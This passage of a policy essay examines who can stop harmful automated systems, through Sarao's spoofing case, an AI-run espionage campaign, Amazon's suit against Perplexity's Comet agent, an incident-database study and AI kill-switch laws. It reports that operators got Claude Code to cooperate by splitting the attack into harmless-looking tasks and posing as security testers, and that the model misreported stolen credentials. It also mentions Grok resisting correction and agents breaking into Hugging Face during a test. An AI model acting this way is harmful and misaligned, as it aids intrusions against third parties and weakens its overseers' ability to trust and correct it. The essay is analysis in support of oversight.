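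On 12 days that the CFTC picked out as examples, Sarao cancelled more than 99 per cent of the program's orders without making a trade. Other traders cancelled less than 49 per cent of their orders of similar size. His orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with seven for other traders overall.

A cancel-all protects a trader from orders the trader no longer wants. Sarao never wanted these orders to be filled, and he cancelled them many times a day as part of the scheme. A faster or more reliable way to cancel would have made the scheme safer for him. A rule requiring traders to leave orders in place for a minimum time would have been a better safeguard, but it would also have stopped honest traders from withdrawing orders at out-of-date prices. Other traders also cancelled a high proportion of their large orders, which suggests that many of them had ordinary reasons to do so.

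On 6 May 2010 the program ran continuously from 11:17 am until 1:40 pm. Its orders made up at least a fifth of all offers to sell. A few minutes later, US share prices plunged in what became known as the flash crash. US authorities say Sarao contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which was one of several causes of the crash. He had already switched the program off when the steepest fall began, so stopping it then would have achieved nothing. Prices stopped falling after the CME paused all trading in these futures for five seconds.

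#### His answers to the exchanges

The CME could halt a whole market within seconds, but Sarao was still trading there five years later. Other traders could not have reported him, because their screens showed only the total orders at each price. The exchange could tell which orders were his and did ask questions.

| Date | Who raised concerns | Sarao's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | The CME, through his broker, about a very large number of cancelled orders | He had spent five minutes showing a friend what high-frequency traders do all day |
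| May 2010 | The CME, which reminded him that orders placed before the market opens must be genuine | He told his broker that he had phoned the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass" |
| July 2010 | Eurex, a German exchange | He entered and deleted every order by hand |
| May 2014 | The UK's financial regulator, at the CFTC's request | He was an "old school" trader with quick reflexes, though he had paid for software to disguise his orders |

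In March 2010 a broker's compliance staff saw that Sarao was using an automated program, so someone could have checked what he told Eurex four months later. The exchanges seem to have asked him for explanations and then largely left him alone. They may have been less eager to shut him out because they earn fees from active traders, and on 4 May 2010 he had the fifth-highest trading volume in these futures.

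He used the program on at least 442 trading days. The Justice Department filed its complaint in February 2015, nearly five years after the CME alerted his broker, and British police arrested him that April. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them (CFTC, 2016). His settlement with the CFTC required him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading for life, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*.

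### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic calls it GTG-1002 and says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

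According to Anthropic, the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators chose the targets and stepped in perhaps four to six times in each attack to make important decisions, such as whether to go further. They got the model to cooperate by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

The operators owned the agent, and their controls seem to have worked well. They could review its progress and approve or refuse the next stage. The spies themselves were giving the human approval that designers of agents often treat as a safeguard. Khan's gate, which reliably holds an action until the owner decides, would have given them better control over the attack.

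Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. None of this required the operators' consent, and Anthropic did not need to know their names to close their accounts.

A ban stops an agent by cutting it off from its model, much as OpenAI's Control Room does. It doesn't recover stolen data or close access the intruders have already gained, so the warnings to the targets were at least as important as the bans. The operators could also try again with new accounts or another company's model. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer could have cut them off.

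#### Doubts about the account

Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Several security specialists criticised the report because it gave no technical evidence that others could use to check it or to look for the same intruders. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender called the report's claims bold and speculative. Others doubted that the agent had done so much of the work alone, or thought that the attackers could have achieved similar results with existing tools. Anthropic first announced that the agent made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

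Anthropic's own report contains some of the evidence against full autonomy. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic sells AI for defending computer systems, which gives it a commercial reason to draw attention to such attacks.

These doubts are mostly about how capable the agent was and who was behind it. They matter less for deciding who could stop it. Even if the agent did only half the work, its owners wanted the intrusions to continue, and the developer was able to close their accounts.

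### Amazon and the Comet shopping agent

Few people would defend Sarao or the spies, but in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, many of Amazon's own customers wanted Perplexity's agent to keep working. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant. Customers can ask it to find a product on Amazon and buy it through their accounts.

The browser runs on the customer's computer. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The customer owns the agent and can stop it, but has no wish to do so just because Amazon objects.

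#### The arguments on each side

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case. Amazon said it could not tell Comet from a human customer and raised concerns about the security of its customers' data.

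Perplexity replied that customers had chosen the tool and were using it in their own accounts. It accused Amazon of trying to suppress competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A customer who sends an agent to buy batteries may never see Amazon's advertisements or the other products it wants to sell.

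Perplexity's weakest point was its refusal to label the agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. A merchant has a fair interest in knowing whether it is dealing with a person or a program, for example to detect fraud. But Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were unwelcome, so identifying the Assistant would probably have ended its shopping on Amazon. An agent that obeyed both of Amazon's rules could not have logged in to buy anything.

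#### The rulings

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data |
| By 17 March | Ninth Circuit appeal court | Suspended the order before it took effect |
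| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancelled the order |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's request to reconsider |
| By 1 December | District court | Dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit and let the rest continue |

Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported that in March, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She followed a Ninth Circuit decision about Power Ventures, which had kept using Facebook accounts with their holders' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, Amazon had the authority to halt any agent on its site, whatever the customer wanted.

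Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, reported that Amazon's loss included the time its staff spent building tools to block Comet. A platform can therefore create part of the required loss by trying to keep an agent out.

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on the narrower question of who had entered Amazon's computers. It held that the customer had, using the Assistant as a tool. The law applies to whoever gains access, and a program is not a person. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. They also thought an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

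The ruling did not give customers a general right to use agents. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for customers. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. Goldman added that the decision could leave customers exposed. If the customer is the one using Amazon's computers, Amazon may have a claim against the customer. Amazon could also close the customer's account, and someone who relies on Amazon might then quickly give up the agent.

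The digital rights organisation EFF thought the court was right that customers operate the tool, but the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, supported Amazon's request to reconsider. The association argued that the decision made it very unclear when a company is responsible for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

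On 21 September, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended suit that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might succeed. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that Amazon could also continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on how the desktop browser worked, so a court could rule differently on a version that worked differently. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity did anything wrong.

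#### A business or a victim?

On 20 September, without waiting for a court to rule, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised features of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without being able to see them.

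The objection about login details is about protecting customers, while the objection about personalised pages is at least partly about protecting Amazon's sales. Amazon says customers lose out because they may see less relevant products. Both objections led to the same block, and it is impossible to tell from the block alone which mattered more.

Probably the strongest objection to giving affected parties their own power to stop an agent is that a party can be affected by an agent without being its victim. Amazon loses something when a customer ignores its advertisements, as a shop does when a customer buys only what is on a list, but such losses are an ordinary part of competition. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity warned the appeal court that platforms could use criminal law to block technology that their own users had chosen. Goldman similarly expects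 website owners to overstate any legal right to exclude people, though he accepts that they need one against hostile attacks.

Amazon's security concerns deserve to be taken seriously, however. In November 2026, Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. If the allegation is true, those owners had a stop control that did not work. A platform might notice such a problem before its customers did.

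Zhang and Xu propose protecting only agents that meet a verifiable standard, which would separate some of these issues. An agent must have the user's explicit authorisation, collect only the data it needs, respect limits on how often it contacts the site, keep records that others can check, and stop when the user withdraws permission. Amazon could have refused an agent that would not identify itself, but Perplexity would have had much less reason to hide the Assistant if identifying it no longer guaranteed a block. Zhang and Xu also expect the best arrangement to give the platform more control where other people's privacy is at stake, and the user more control where the agent creates most of the value.

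### Who judged each claim

| | Sarao | GTG-1002 | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to continue | Sarao | The spies | Perplexity and the customers who used Comet |
| Who objected first | The CME | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Who judged the claim | US authorities and a federal court | Anthropic | Two federal courts |
| What they did | Charged him, then made him pay and banned him | Closed the accounts and warned the targets | One ordered the agent out, and the other cancelled the order |
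| Time taken | Almost five years from the CME's alert to the first charges | Ten days from detection | Nine months from the suit to the appeal ruling |

Anthropic was by far the quickest. It could see the activity on its own service, its terms let it close accounts, and it did not have to hear the other side first. That freedom also makes a developer's mistakes harder to correct. An honest security tester's work can look much like an attack, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. If a developer closes a tester's account by mistake, the tester may have to appeal to that same developer.

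The courts were slow but more careful. Perplexity could answer Amazon's claims, and a higher court could correct a decision it thought was wrong. The Ninth Circuit suspended the March order within about a week, so customers never lost the use of the agent because of that order. For Sarao's victims, though, the same kind of process took years, and he kept trading until near the end.

In two of the cases, the platform had the best view of what was happening. The CME had good evidence of deception but accepted poor answers. Amazon blocked Muse from its site, but it was judging its own complaint against a company whose agent competes with Amazon's shopping tools. Muse could still shop elsewhere, which limited the damage if Amazon was wrong. A ban by the developer would have ended all of the agent's work, so it should require stronger evidence.

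### The cost of stopping the wrong agent

Suppose a merchant complains about the print shop's agent and asks the cloud company running it to pause the agent for an hour while someone investigates. The pause costs the shop *b*, the value of an hour of the agent's work. The complaint is true with probability *p*, and if it is true, the pause prevents harm of *H*. The pause is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *b*. With *b* at $50 and *H* at $400, it is worthwhile if the chance that the complaint is true is above 12.5 per cent.

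People will complain more if complaints work, which weakens the apparent case for pausing an agent before investigating. Suppose the cloud company receives 50 complaints like this one and 20 are true. Pausing every agent costs owners $2,500 and prevents $8,000 of harm. Rival printers then learn that a complaint will halt a competitor's purchasing, and they send 350 false ones. The pauses now cost owners $20,000 but still prevent only $8,000 of harm. The company would do better to ignore every complaint than to pause every agent, but that would leave the 20 real victims without help.

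Something similar has happened with copyright complaints. Under a 1998 US law, a website host can avoid liability by promptly removing material when someone complains that it infringes copyright. In 2023 Google sued two men, accusing them of using false complaints to remove more than 117,000 web addresses from its search results and disadvantage their competitors. The law lets the person who posted the material object, and the host may then restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. That would be far too slow for an agent's owner, since the print shop could run out of toner in a few days.

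Making complainants pay for false complaints would help deter them. A rival who expected to gain $60 from an hour's pause would have no reason to complain if the shop required a $100 deposit and kept it when a complaint proved false. A merchant losing $400 an hour would still complain. US federal courts do something similar when they require someone seeking a temporary order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. But a deposit also discourages honest people who are short of money or unsure of their facts. Scott Shambaugh, for example, would have had to risk his own money to stop an attack on himself before he knew who was behind it.

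The cost of a mistake also depends on how many people use the agent. If 100,000 customers each gain ten cents an hour from a shopping agent, pausing it for everyone costs them $10,000 an hour. A platform's loss of $2,000 an hour would not justify that pause, even if all the platform's claims were true. The loss might justify a narrower measure, such as a limit on how often the agent can load the platform's pages.

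The balance was very different for a single trader like Sarao. He made about $40 million from these futures over roughly 800 days of trading, or $50,000 a day. If the CME had suspended him for 20 trading days in 2010 while it checked his answers, and he had turned out to be honest, the suspension would have cost him about $1 million. His broker already had the records that would have shown he was dishonest.

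## How often AI systems are stopped, and what the law asks of owners

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a non-profit maintains. He used the May 2026 version, which contained 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400. In 187 of these, AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

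Without seeing each other's answers, the two models read the same reports on each incident and recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. They agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second.

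Perez settled most disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and decided some himself. He also re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake. The figures on possible stops are less reliable than the others.

### Incidents without a stop

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. Perez counts a halt as a stop only if it interrupts harm in progress. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez records no stop because the collision was already over.

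The number of recorded stops is also low because the database covers only publicly reported incidents. If the print shop's manager spots an order for ten times the usual paper and cancels it within a minute, no journalist will write about it. Owners may therefore stop their own systems in time far more often than the 80 per cent figure suggests.

People and institutions, not built-in switches, were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

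- 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day, after it began posting racist messages;
- 58 were government orders, such as the US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019;
- 41 were court orders, such as one in 2022 that halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro;
- 34 were cut-offs by platforms, cloud companies or similar providers;
- 32 were technical stops that worked inside the system in real time.

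The 76 private decisions include cases in which a developer withdrew a product from everyone, so they are not a count of stops by owners. Microsoft both developed Tay and ran it. Perez gives no separate figure for owners.

### Unused controls and missing powers

Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, someone could have used an existing control or legal power but did not. In the other 632, something necessary for a stop was missing.

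In 126 of these incidents, the necessary technology was missing. For example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky. In the other 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it.

One of the 506 concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard the challenges let its use continue. The courts using COMPAS could have stopped at any time, but no institution had the job of reviewing it and making them stop.

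When an owner could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to, the case can reasonably be described as either an unused stop or a missing power. The models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez counted the stop as available where no other rule applied. The study therefore cannot give a reliable number of owners who had a working control and ignored it.

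The figure of 506 also depends heavily on deepfakes, and taking down a fake video is a different task from halting an agent. Perez decided in advance to record a missing legal authority whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms. At least one model cited this rule in 404 of the 506 incidents. Without those 404, missing authority would be slightly less common than missing technology. To check the rule's effect, Perez reclassified only the 78 incidents in which it had settled a disagreement, and the share with missing authority fell from 80 per cent to between 68 and 77 per cent.

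### How agentic systems differ

Perez's agentic systems include robotaxis and patrolling robots as well as software agents, as long as they work with little human supervision. Combining his published totals and percentages gives this breakdown:

| | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
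| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

Agentic systems had the highest rate of stops, at 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic systems. This may be partly because self-driving cars, unlike purchasing agents, often need a permit that a regulator can suspend, as California did with the company Pony.ai in 2021.

When something needed to stop an agentic system was missing, it was usually technology, a result Perez emphasises. For owners, the more important result is that a stop was available but unused in 47 agentic incidents. These make up 57 per cent of the agentic incidents that nobody stopped, compared with 26 per cent for non-agentic systems. Knight Capital's staff and MJ Rathbun's operator also seem to have had some way to stop their systems but left them running.

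This is weak evidence about agents like the print shop's. Perez warns that autonomy was especially hard for the models to classify. About two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, and only 6 of the 30 with missing technology involved software agents. Two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it in 2025.

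### The EU's stop button and duty to suspend

The EU AI Act has one rule about the control used to stop an AI system and another about when an owner must stop the system. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, assess borrowers or run critical infrastructure.

Article 14(4)(e) of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that the person overseeing it can intervene or stop it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, but the Act does not define "safe state".

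Article 26(5) requires the owner, whom the Act calls the deployer, to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If the owner has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

If the print shop used an agent to sort job applications and the manager noticed that it rejected every applicant over 50, she would probably have to stop using it and report the problem. Her purchasing agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so Article 26(5) would not require her to stop it even if it were bringing down the paper merchant's website. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes does not count as a deployer.

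Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

When it applies, Article 26(5) will give owners a reason to stop an agent even if it is not causing them losses. It also requires monitoring, so owners will not be able to avoid the duty by failing to check for risks. But Perez points out that the deployer decides whether the risk is serious enough, relying on the provider's instructions and with no independent way to test the system. The duty also covers only the deployer's own use. If a thousand firms use the same faulty recruitment agent and one suspends it, the agent keeps running at the other 999 until the provider or an authority acts.

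The Act is also more precise about whom to notify than about how to stop a system that several companies help to run. A deployer must tell the provider, and a provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors and deployers, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

### The other binding laws

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

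| Law | Who must stop the system or service | What prompts the stop | Can it reach an ordinary owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, providers and, by restricting or recalling a system, national authorities | A risk or a breach of the Act | Yes, if the system is high-risk and the owner uses it for work |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Anyone who develops, uses or provides the technology, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | Yes |
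| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | AI businesses, on a minister's order | A breach of the Act's safety duties | Only if the owner sells AI or services that use it |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers; authorities can also require a suspension | A serious incident | Its duty to respond is on developers and providers |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers | Illegal content | No |
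| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers | A major security threat | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee, after the provider revokes its licence | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | Only if the owner altered a licensed system |

The Korean law on informatization is the broadest for owners, since it lets the head of a central government agency ask any user to shut a system down, and the user must comply unless there is good cause not to. But it covers only imminent danger to people's lives or bodies, so it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh or Hugging Face. Perez also doubts that it would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the central government, with no dedicated organisation to use it.

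Other rules cover reporting or planning but do not require anyone to stop a system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make developers of the most advanced models report serious safety incidents, but neither law gives anyone the power to halt a model. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends having ways to disengage or deactivate a system, but it is voluntary.

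### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

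These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, suspend particular accounts, cut off users' access and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take proportionate steps. The bill would not give the government direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the company would carry out the order itself. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

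The bill places no duty on ordinary owners, and it exempts AI that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The secretary could still stop an owner's agent by having the developer suspend an account or a pattern of use, which might be useful when nobody can identify the owner.

It also creates a risk for owners. If officials singled out the print shop's account by mistake, the developer would have to try to notify the shop, but only the developer could appeal under the bill. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to court, but it might not think one small customer was worth a lawsuit.

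The definition of a covered incident is both too narrow and too wide. It is too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of the test, though the government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment.

However, the bill treats it as a loss of control if a system pursues any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Other harm from unintended conduct qualifies only if at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million, but this category has no minimum. Read literally, the category could include an agent that decides on its own to insult a software maintainer.

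Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute think tank told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop such attacks. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. That is a good reason to require a working shutdown control, but it doesn't address Thierer's concern about who would use it.

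The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and it had not become law when Perez published the latest version of his article on 4 October. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A capacity to stop at several sites

Since no single control stops everything an agent does, Perez proposes a legal duty for whoever controls each site to maintain a working stop and use it when ordered. For the print shop's agent, the duty would apply to the developer and the cloud company as well as the shop. Before the agent started work, they would agree on how to stop it together. If the manager was ill and unreachable, the developer could stop the model from answering and the cloud company could shut down the server.

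He also wants a public agency to be able to order emergency stops by cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. Voluntary cooperation can work, but it is fragile. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it. One participant said nobody could force the others to do anything, because they would have quit.

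The obvious objection is that the more people who can stop an agent, the more often someone will stop it without good reason. Suppose six parties can each stop the shop's agent. In any month, each has a 1 per cent chance of stopping it by mistake. If the agent is doing real harm, each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it. If they act independently, the results are as follows:

| Who can stop the agent | Chance of a wrongful stop in a month | Chance that a harmful agent keeps running |
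|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | 1% | 50% |
| Any one of the six | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Any two of the six, if they agree | 0.15% | 10.9% |

Letting any of the six act alone makes wrongful stops almost six times as likely. Requiring two to agree does better on both counts than letting the owner decide alone. However, real parties would not be fully independent. For example, a rival printer could send the same false complaint to all six. Waiting for a second opinion also takes time. The other five know less than the owner about what the agent is supposed to do, so they would probably make more mistakes.

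Perez's proposal partly avoids the objection because he separates the ability to stop an agent from the right to decide whether to stop it. A cloud company could be required to keep a switch and use it only on a valid order, so adding switches would not by itself add people who can make a wrong decision. But an impostor would have more switches to try, so each company would have to check who sent the order and whether that person may require that particular stop.

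Some researchers propose building the control into processors, which would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing their permission to run. Like a timed cancel-all, this would protect people when nobody gives the order to stop. But a missed renewal would also wrongly stop every agent running on those processors.

An order to restrict access to an AI model can cut off more users than it covers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

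Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. The government disclosed no specific security finding, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was justified. The order clearly affected many people it was not aimed at. For example, a US firm whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have had to find another model, though the firm had done nothing wrong.

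Under Perez's proposal, an emergency order would have to give reasons, name the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other users and set out the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary, and those affected could ask for a prompt review. In June these rules would have forced the government to explain the stop, and might have ended it sooner. But Anthropic would still have been unable to tell its users apart, so even a narrower order might have cut off everyone.

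Perez also suggests a delay before some actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer, and an email service could keep deleted messages recoverable. If a supplier held an unusually large paper order for an hour, the manager would have time to cancel it herself, and nobody else would need the power to stop her agent. He would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.
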